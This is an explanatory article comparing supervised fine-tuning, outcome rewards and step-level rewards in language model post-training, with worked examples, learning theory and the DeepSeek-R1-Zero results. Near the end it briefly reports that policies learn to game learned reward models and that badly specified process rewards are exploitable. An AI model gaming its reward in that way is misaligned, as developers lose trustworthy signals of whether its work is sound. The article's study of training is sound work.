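# Learning from complete examples, outcome feedback and step-level feedback in language model training

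## The three training signals and how each changes a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a response, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. In a second phase, called post-training, they train it to answer questions and solve problems, which requires some signal about which responses are good.

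Post-training mostly uses three kinds of signal. In imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to assign higher probability to every token in finished examples. Outcome feedback is one score for a whole response, based on its final result. Step-level feedback, also known as process supervision, is a separate judgment on each intermediate step.

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token. An attempt is one complete response sampled from the model; many papers call it a "rollout" or "trajectory". Because responses are sampled,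 a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The base model is the model before the training under discussion.

Models that solve multi-step problems usually write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that ends in the answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of mathematical reasoning, notes that a single logical error can derail a much longer solution. The researchers trained their model to put each step on its own line so that human judges could mark the steps one at a time.

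A small problem shows how the signals differ. A school buys 3 boxes of 12 pens and returns 7 pens. How many are left? The model writes "3 × 12 = 36", which is right, and then "36 − 7 = 28", which is wrong.

### Imitation

Imitation makes no use of this attempt. A person or a stronger model writes a correct solution ending in 29, and training raises the probability of that text. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on post-training, gives the quantity to minimise, the loss, as a sum over the tokens of the example:

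$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the prompt, y*ₜ for the token at position t of the written solution, and π for the probability the model gives that token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the solution. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient on each token's raw score has size one minus the token's probability, so it is about ten times as large for the second token as for the first.

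The loss on a token depends on how probable the model found it, regardless of how much it matters to the solution. Suppose the written solution opens with "Altogether", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.01, the "36" 0.9 and the "29" 0.75. The opening word adds 4.6 to the loss, while the two numbers together add about 0.4. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, cites evidence that a model trained this way can pick up its teacher's style and confidence without the teacher's accuracy. Imitation also doesn't mark 28 as wrong. The probability of 28 falls only because the probability of 29 rises and probabilities must sum to one.

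Training on complete examples uses the same loss as pretraining. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains that the main differences are the data and the masking. The loss excludes prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions.

Complete examples come in two easily confused forms. One shows the reasoning, such as "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 7 = 29". The other gives only the answer, "29", and leaves the model to reach it directly or by steps that no example has shown it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists supervised fine-tuning as a case of outcome supervision. That label fits answer-only examples reasonably well, but not worked solutions, where the loss covers every token of the reasoning. Comparisons between imitation and the other signals therefore depend a good deal on which form of example the experimenters used.

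### Outcome feedback

With outcome feedback, the model writes the text and a verifier (a program or model) checks whether the result is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if the verifier finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise, so the attempt ending in 28 gets 0.

To turn that number into a change in the model, developers use a policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the family of methods to one line:

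$$\Delta\theta \propto w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make yₜ, the token at position t, more probable given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The weight wₜ sets how far to move, and its sign determines whether the token becomes more or less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, expresses a range of training methods, including imitation, as this one gradient with different sources of text and different weights. In imitation, the weight is 1 for every token of the example.

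For outcome feedback, the usual weight is the advantage, which is how much better the attempt did than the policy's average from the same point. In an invented example, the model gets the multiplication right 80% of the time and, when it does, gets the subtraction right 75% of the time. A wrong multiplication always leads to a wrong answer, so the model solves the problem in 60% of attempts. The failed attempt scored 0, so its advantage is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The simpler algorithms, including those that estimate the average from a group of attempts at the same question, apply this advantage to every token. Training therefore lowers the probability of the correct step "3 × 12 = 36" as well as the incorrect step "36 − 7 = 28".

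Working out which steps caused a good or bad result is called the credit assignment problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 incorrect attempts collected during training and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the attempt. They also took 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and restarted the model from the correct openings of its own failed attempts. On 8 of the problems, all 32 original attempts had failed, but at least one restart reached the right answer. The correct openings were clearly worth keeping, although some of the recovery may be luck because the restarts gave the model many extra tries.

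Over enough attempts, outcome feedback strengthens the correct first step, "3 × 12 = 36", even though some attempts that begin with it fail. The step gets a weight of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 in a successful attempt and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 in a failed one. Three quarters of the attempts that begin with it succeed, so its average weight is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = +0.15. The updates are noisy, however, because individual attempts push in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues describe this conflict between attempts that share an opening and then diverge, and Lambert notes that sparse rewards increase the variance of the updates.

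Tokens can receive different weights even when the only real feedback is a single score at the end. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second model to predict that score from each point in the text. It can then use the predictions to give different tokens different advantages. How well it assigns credit depends on how accurate those predictions are.

### Step-level feedback

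Under step-level feedback a judge looks at the two lines separately, approves the multiplication and rejects the subtraction. The update is the same policy gradient with a separate advantage Aₖ for each step k:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{k} A_k \sum_{t \in \text{step } k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the invented example, the model's chance of success is 0.60 before it writes anything. After a correct multiplication the chance is 0.75, so the first step has an advantage of +0.15. After "36 − 7 = 28" the chance is 0, so the second step has an advantage of −0.75. The two add up to −0.60, the advantage of the whole attempt. With perfect judgments, step-level feedback therefore divides up the same total that outcome feedback spreads evenly. The first step gets its +0.15 from one attempt, while outcome feedback would give it that value only as an average over many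 attempts.

In practice, judges rarely estimate the chance of success. Lightman and colleagues had people label each step positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions. These labels are about whether a step is correct, and Lambert observes that this may not match whether the model is on the right path. In the pens problem, "3 × 7 = 21" is true but useless. A judge who checks only correctness would approve it, even though its advantage would be about zero.

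The algorithm matters as well as the labels. In *DeepSeekMath* the weight on a token is the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If the multiplication scores +1 and the subtraction −1, the multiplication gets a weight of 0 and the subtraction −1, so the correct step is neither reinforced nor discouraged. Some other methods average the step scores into a single number for the whole attempt. Liu and colleagues object that this discards the location of the error the judge found. Their method places a reward at the end of the correct opening of a failed attempt, so that the multiplication gets more credit than the subtraction.

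### Reward models

Human judges are too slow and expensive to mark every attempt in a large training run, so developers often train models to do it. An outcome reward model scores whole attempts, while a process reward model scores individual steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome model to predict whether a solution is correct, using labels that came mostly from an automatic check of the final answer. They trained their process model on step labels to predict the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied those probabilities to score the solution. If the model gives 0.98 to "3 × 12 = 36" and 0.05 to "36 − 7 = 28", the solution scores 0.049.

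Outcome labels and step labels carry the same information about a solution in which every step is right. When a solution fails, an outcome label shows that it contains a mistake somewhere, while step labels show where the first mistake is. The two also differ when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty steps. If the model had written "3 × 12 = 35" and then "35 − 7 = 29", the two errors would have cancelled out, and a check of the final answer would have passed the attempt.

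Reward models are distinct from the training signals. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines the signals by the data: outcome supervision records a sequence of steps with one total reward, and process supervision records the sequence with a reward after each step. The paper notes that a process reward model need not be trained on step-by-step labels, because step scores can be estimated from final results. In a 2023 study, OpenAI researchers used step labels to train a reward model, which then picked the best of many solutions. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so their results are evidence about judging attempts, and only indirectly about training a policy.

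### Who wrote the text, and how often feedback arrives

Arguments about the three signals often conflate who wrote the text the model trains on with how often feedback arrives. Training is on-policy if the text consists of the model's own current attempts, and off-policy if it comes from another source, such as a person, a stronger model or an old version of the same model. Feedback is dense if it arrives on every token or step, and sparse if it arrives once per attempt.

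| | Dense: every token or step | Sparse: once per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy: the model's own current attempts** | Step-level feedback | Outcome feedback |
| **Off-policy: text from another source** | Imitation | Stored attempts, each with one total score |

The table shows the usual arrangement, but developers can also put step labels on stored attempts, as the OpenAI labellers did. Density is also a matter of degree, and feedback on steps is sparser than feedback on tokens. On-policy distillation also belongs in the top left cell, because a student model writes attempts and developers use a teacher model's probabilities to grade every token.

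Off-policy text gives a model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A good written solution to the pens problem never contains "36 − 7 = 28", so imitation doesn't teach the model what to do after writing it, such as adding the 7 back and noticing that the total is 35. Thinking Machines calls the result compounding error: an early mistake puts the model in a situation that its examples never covered, and each further token may take it farther away. The problem is worst in long responses. On-policy training avoids it because the model learns from its own attempts, including the mistakes. But when the feedback is sparse, each attempt provides little information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, regardless of the attempt's length. The company compares outcome feedback to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won, and imitation to watching a grandmaster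 play from positions that a novice seldom reaches.

The bottom right cell gets less attention, but it allows a cleaner test of the first question than comparing imitation with reinforcement learning, which changes both things at once. In 2024 *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a method that samples attempts, keeps the ones with correct answers and trains the model to imitate them. One version sampled attempts from the model as it stood before this training, the other from the model as it changed. On two benchmarks they scored about the same at first, but the version with fresh attempts later scored clearly higher, as one would expect once the model had drifted from its starting point. However, on-policy outcome feedback does not always beat imitation. In a small 2026 experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Nie found that gentle imitation raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics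 from 44.8% to 51.2%, while a light run of on-policy outcome feedback reached only 47.2%.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two models' probabilities are, also depends on which model wrote the text. It is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for a piece of text, averaged over text that one of them writes. In forward KL the teacher writes the text, so the student is penalised heavily for giving almost no probability to text the teacher is likely to write. In reverse KL the student writes the text, and is penalised for producing what the teacher almost never would. Suppose a teacher solves the pens problem by subtraction half the time and by counting backwards the other half, and a student always subtracts. The reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69, while the forward KL is infinite because the student never counts backwards. According to PKU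 ML Agent Group's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a set of Chinese lecture slides, forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might produce, and reverse KL pushes it to keep to what the teacher produces most often. Imitation reduces forward KL, while reinforcement learning, according to Thinking Machines, generally optimises a form of reverse KL.

### Positions and disputed questions

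Defenders of complete examples stress that the model learns from every token and that an example can contain steps it would never have found by itself. Those who favour outcome feedback point first to cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes outcome rewards as cheap and scalable wherever a verifier exists, and process rewards as harder to collect and easier to exploit when badly specified. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) reports that interest in process rewards declined once strong outcome-based systems appeared. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) credits step-level feedback with more faithful reasoning, but also reports that it can produce needlessly long chains. Some AI safety researchers support judging steps for a different reason, because they would rather have people approve what a system does at each stage than reward whatever gets results. A growing group of methods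 tries to combine the signals. Researchers still disagree about whether outcome feedback creates new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at what its base model could sometimes do already. They also dispute how much step-level feedback speeds up learning, since outcome feedback can find the good steps too if it averages over enough attempts. Other open questions are whether a right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning, or whether cancelling errors like 35 − 7 = 29 are common enough to matter, and which signal generalises best to problems unlike those in training.

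## The case for complete examples

A worked solution gives a model something to learn at every token. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), a study of how to shorten training examples, researchers collected 283,335 correct reasoning traces (chains of thought) from a stronger "teacher" model. The traces averaged 1,689 tokens on grade-school mathematics and 6,923 on graduate-level science questions. A student model that imitates a science trace of average length adjusts its probabilities for nearly 7,000 tokens, whereas outcome feedback would give it a single score.

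Imitation also needs no verifier. A law firm that wants a model to draft contracts needs good contracts to train it on, but not a program that can tell good contracts from bad ones.

Defenders of imitation mainly argue that it can teach behaviour the model would almost never produce by itself. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, developers using outcome feedback would have to sample about a million attempts before one scored 1. Until then every attempt scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model doesn't change. Training on a worked solution changes the model immediately, however unlikely the model was to produce it. Thinking Machines describes imitation as adding support for new tokens, and methods based on reverse KL as choosing among things the model can already write. Its example is an assistant that has to know a company's internal documents. No pretrained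 model has seen them, so a model of any size can only guess at their contents. Researchers disagree about how strictly outcome feedback is also limited to what the model can already write.

### How far imitation scales

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model four times its size. After 400,000 prompts, the student scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, each doubling of the data added about the same number of points. From this trend, the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts. That is five times the data for three more problems, or a little over four points per doubling. On the same trend, reaching 80% would take about 10 million prompts.

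The company calls its estimate optimistic, since the trend could stall. But other small models have reached such scores through imitation. Two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, scored 55.5% and 69.7% after training on 800,000 prompts with traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. A later 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 86%, though DeepSeek did not specify the number of prompts. The results evidently depend on the quality of the teacher and of the student's pretraining as well as on the amount of data. The main weakness in the case for imitation is still the computation needed for the last few points, since on-policy distillation can raise the score from 60% to 70% with much less.

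The traces in the Thinking Machines experiment came from OpenThoughts, an open project that Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, the project ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to decide how to build its set of 1.2 million traces. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on an earlier set of one million traces matched DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size on AIME and on a coding benchmark.

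Adding more data is not always the best use of effort. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training sets of 200 to 51,200 traces and found that training repeatedly on a smaller set works better than adding new traces. The log-linear part of the Thinking Machines curve begins at about the size of the largest of these sets, so the two results cover different ranges. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that gains level off after about 1,000 examples. However, its student models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the gains were mainly in shorter responses. One student scored 50% on AIME 2024 with both 200 and 500 examples, but its responses fell from 16,400 tokens to 12,800.

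### Why it helps to show the steps

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on examples with and without reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model scored 0.76% before training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on reasoning traces from three commercial models, it scored between 52% and 55%. The effect was much weaker on MATH, a harder benchmark, where the model scored 11.25% after training on answers alone and between 12% and 16% after training on traces.

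Two things probably contribute to the large gap on GSM8K. Traces give the student more information during training, and they teach it to write out steps during the test, which lets it work through the calculation before answering. A student trained on bare answers tends to answer immediately.

Learning theorists have studied the information part separately. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a fixed rule that takes the text so far and outputs the next token. Applying the rule T times produces a chain of T tokens, and the last token is the answer. An unknown rule from a known class generates the training data. The learner sees either whole chains or only final answers, and must predict that rule's answers to new prompts.

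The number of examples required depends on how flexible the class is. For rules with two possible outputs, the usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can together produce every possible pattern of outputs. Joshi and colleagues proved that for some classes of VC dimension D, a learner that sees fewer than DT/2 final answers has at least an 80% chance of getting a quarter or more of new prompts wrong. With D = 100 and T = 1,000, DT/2 is 50,000. If the examples show the chain, the number required grows only in proportion to D log T, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7.

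In the proof, a chain of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 examples of the same rule, each pairing some text with the token that follows it. A learner that sees only the answer has to consider every chain that might have led to it. With two symbols, there can be as many as 2ᵀ chains of length T.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) later removed the remaining log T, showing that with visible steps, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the chain's length, T. With answers alone, nearly any rate is possible, from no growth to growth in proportion to T, depending on the class, so visible steps don't always save examples.

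*CoT Information* (2025) gives a way to measure how much seeing the steps reduces the number of examples needed in a particular case. To get the error rate below ε from answers alone, a learner ordinarily needs examples in proportion to 1/ε, because a rule that is wrong 1% of the time produces a wrong answer only about once in a hundred examples. Its steps may reveal the fault much sooner. The paper replaces ε with a quantity that measures how well answers and steps together expose such a rule. If that quantity is 0.5 when ε is 0.01, the learner needs about a fiftieth as many examples.

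*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines whether a long chain takes any more examples to learn than a single token when the same rule is used at every step. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) explain in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* that it does not. The learner that achieves this optimum is far too slow to run, so they propose a practical substitute that trains several imitators on random resamples of the data and lets them vote on each token. For chains of 1,000 tokens and 95% confidence, 16 imitators are enough. Voting works because most imitators are right at any given step, even if different ones are wrong at different steps.

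The greatest benefit of visible steps may be in computing time. Joshi and colleagues consider rules that output 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits passes a threshold. When the steps are visible, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find a matching rule in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules from answers alone, assuming that certain well-known cryptographic problems are hard. The answers may well contain enough information to identify the rule, but extracting it would take too long.

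*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) had already shown such a gap experimentally. The model reads a string of bits and has to decide whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. A guess that gets all but one of the hidden positions right still predicts no better than chance, so the learner has no partial success to build on. The intermediate steps give the result for pairs of hidden bits, then for groups of four, and so on. A transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) learned the 32-bit version within 100,000 training steps when given these intermediate results, but had learned nothing after more than 2 million without them. The paper also proves that answer-only training takes exponentially long for one form of gradient descent, though other researchers have found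 ways around this with specially chosen starting parameters.

Most of this theory assumes that the visible chain comes from a rule in the class the student is learning, but a real teacher's traces may not suit the student. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that a trace with a correct answer can still teach poorly if it skips steps, rambles or uses unfamiliar expressions. It found that answer-only training did better than training on the original traces on one benchmark and worse on another. *Hint Tuning* found that a model learned better from its own traces than from those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, whose notation and level of detail differed from the student's. Thinking Machines likewise found that training a model on its own text preserved its chat skills better than training it on a larger model's text.

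Developers sometimes can't get a teacher model's reasoning traces because the company that owns it hides them. *TraceForge* (2026) trains a second model to write a plausible trace for a known answer, in the style of the student's own model family. It cites an earlier method in which training on reconstructed traces worked better than training on answers alone, and occasionally better than training on the original traces, though results on coding were weaker. A trace can therefore be useful without accurately recording how the teacher reached its answer.

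### Compounding error

Imitation gives a model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded the loss from compounding error by a term that grows with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, and that after its first mistake it is lost for good. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs that step and all later ones. The expected number of lost steps is

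$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

If the chance of error is 0.001 per step, a model that never recovers from a mistake loses about 19 of 200 steps on average. It makes a mistake in only 18% of attempts, but when it does, it loses about half the attempt on average. A model that recovers at once loses an average of only 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 steps. Doubling the length to 400 steps nearly quadruples the average loss without recovery, to about 70 steps, but only doubles the loss with recovery.

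Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first imitates an expert. It then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the learner on everything, and repeats. The training data gradually comes to include the situations the learner's own mistakes lead to. They tested DAgger on handwriting recognition and two video games, Super Mario Bros. and a racing game, and it outperformed earlier approaches on the games.

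DAgger helps only if mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the largest loss that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches by itself then loses at most uTε. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back, so u is small, and with u = 1 the bound in the example above is 0.2. If the mistake is driving over a cliff, u is large, and with u = 200 the bound is 40, the same as the original quadratic bound T²ε. DAgger also requires an expert who is available throughout training, which is expensive when the expert is a person. This is much easier with a teacher model, and on-policy distillation descends from DAgger.

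The bound of Ross and Bagnell left open whether a cleverer learner could escape quadratic growth. In fact, plain imitation solves their own worst-case example perfectly after a single demonstration, as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They then proved that in general there is no escape. For any learner, some task exists on which it falls short of the expert by at least an amount proportional to

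$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

where |S| is the number of possible situations and N the number of demonstrations. A task ten times as long can thus need a hundred times as many demonstrations. The result holds even if the learner may question the expert as it goes, as DAgger does. In a situation that never came up in training, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads.

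### When longer examples do no harm

A language model is quite different from the learner in that proof, for which practice in one situation is no help in another. The model applies the same parameters at every token. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed how much this matters. (Behaviour cloning is the field's name for plain imitation of recorded demonstrations.) For a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

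$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the expert's average total reward minus the imitator's. R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the imitator can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the imitator chooses among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, then 100,000 demonstrations keep its accuracy within about 6 percentage points of the expert's, with 95% confidence, whether the solutions are 200 tokens long or 20,000.

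This is compatible with the arithmetic of compounding error, because that arithmetic holds ε fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the attempt. Longer demonstrations contain more tokens, and if the model uses the same parameters at every step, the extra tokens can reduce the error per step enough to offset the extra steps. The proof depends on the logarithmic loss, which language model developers already use. Minimising it amounts to fitting the probability of the whole sequence. The older analysis counted wrong actions one at a time, and the quadratic bound is tight for learners that do so.

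The guarantee requires that the learner's set of policies include the expert's and not grow with the length of the task. The total reward must also stay bounded, as it does when only the final answer counts. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T and so does the bound. Many experts, including teacher models that sample their tokens, are not deterministic. For them, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If each step also earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

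In the researchers' tests, length made little difference when a simulated figure learned to walk or a program learned an Atari game, but it hurt performance in a language task where the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer strings, so the set of policies has to grow too.

The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the student can represent the teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when it can't, as can happen when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. They compared the trained student's distance from the teacher with the smallest distance the student could have reached. For any method that adds up a loss over individual tokens, the ratio of the first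 distance to the second can grow in proportion to the length of the text. A different method avoids this in principle, but it takes too much computation to be practical. They also showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the dependence on length, even for a simple class of models.

Compounding error is therefore a risk for small students of large teachers. But these are worst-case results, and the AIME scores show that 8-billion-parameter students can imitate traces thousands of tokens long with considerable success. The traces probably help because they often include false starts and corrections, which give students some examples of recovering from mistakes that polished solutions lack.

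### The demonstrator as a ceiling

Foster and colleagues compare the imitator with the expert, without assuming that the expert is good. A perfect copy of a teacher that solves 60% of problems would also solve 60%. In 2023, imitators often seemed to be much less accurate than their teachers. That year, Gudibande and colleagues reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that students can copy a teacher's style without matching its accuracy.

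The later successes with reasoning traces show that this was not a general limit on imitation. A student that copied only DeepSeek-R1's manner would not solve 55% or 86% of competition problems, because each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a confident tone doesn't help to guess it. Students probably learn more from the newer examples because these show the working. A student trained on short, fluent answers learns what answers look like but little about how to find them, so the 2023 finding is still a fair warning about examples of that kind.

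Developers can also raise the ceiling by choosing which demonstrations to keep. *Compress-Distill* kept only traces with correct answers. The makers of Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a set of 16,700 DeepSeek-R1 traces described in the *Test-Time Scaling* review, did the same, checking the mathematics against known answers and running tests on the code. After such filtering, the student imitates only the teacher's successful attempts. If a teacher solves a problem in 60% of attempts, a student that perfectly copied the remaining traces would solve it every time. But filtering requires a verifier, which imitation was supposed to avoid, and it doesn't help with problems that the teacher never solves.

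A learner can also surpass its demonstrators without a verifier if the demonstrators make different mistakes. Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently. Their majority answer is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. A learner that trains on all three and always gives the answer it finds most probable can approach that accuracy. The gain disappears if the experts share the same misconception, and traces from a single teacher are likely to repeat the same mistakes.

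## The case for outcome feedback

Outcome feedback doesn't require demonstrations, so the model isn't limited by a demonstrator's skill. The model only has to succeed occasionally, and a verifier has to recognise when it does. Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes, including many who couldn't have solved it. A model trained this way can therefore learn methods that nobody has shown it.

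In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account of DeepSeek's reasoning models, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that human examples can even limit a model. A model that copies human reasoning doesn't explore better methods that people never use, and written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them. The researchers therefore skipped imitation and trained a large model on results alone.

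### Scoring attempts against one another

They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. For each question the model writes a group of G attempts, and the verifier gives each one a score r. The advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. These figures follow the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which averages the squared deviations over all 8 attempts. Some software divides by 7 instead, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention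 as well as on the size of the group.

If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also 0, so developers add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will fail every attempt in a group of 16 about 85% of the time. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points out that hard problems provide little guidance for this reason, and the chance of success usually shrinks as tasks get longer.

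Lambert observes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A single success among 8 attempts gets +2.65, while a success in an evenly split group gets +1. The extra weight helps on hard problems, where successes are rare and worth learning from. But a single failure among 8 attempts at an easy problem gets −2.65, even if it was only a slip.

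The full objective also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. With ε = 0.2, a successful attempt has no further effect once its probability has risen by 20%, and a failed attempt has no further effect once its probability has fallen by 20%. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty.

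GRPO uses the group average in place of the second model that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains to predict the final score. According to the supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, that second model is usually about as large as the policy, and it predicts poorly for long chains of thought because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a test with a 16-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but nearly as well after tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it is simpler and takes less compute.

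### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is the best-known public demonstration of outcome feedback without imitation. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. In a short prompt, they told it to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no hint about how to reason.

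Two equally weighted rules determined the reward. The accuracy reward depended on whether a mathematical answer matched the reference answer or a program passed test cases, and the format reward depended on whether the tags were correct. The researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that a policy learns to game them in large training runs.

Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek puts the rental cost at $202,000, excluding the cost of the base model.

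The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Responses also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had trained the model to write them. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the limit on response length to 65,536 tokens, so part of the gain came from allowing longer responses.

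Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls the model "quite influential". Its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it didn't learn to reason from nothing. To address the concern that the model had learned from those answers, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first commercial reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. That gain doesn't settle the dispute over whether outcome feedback gives models new abilities.

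How well outcome feedback works also depends on the base model. DeepSeek's early runs with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B probably did better because of its specialised pretraining. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on AIME through outcome feedback, but the same base model reached 72.6% by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Imitation was therefore the better choice for a developer with a small model and access to a strong teacher. But the teacher had learned much of its reasoning from outcome feedback, and a developer working on the most capable models has no stronger model to imitate.

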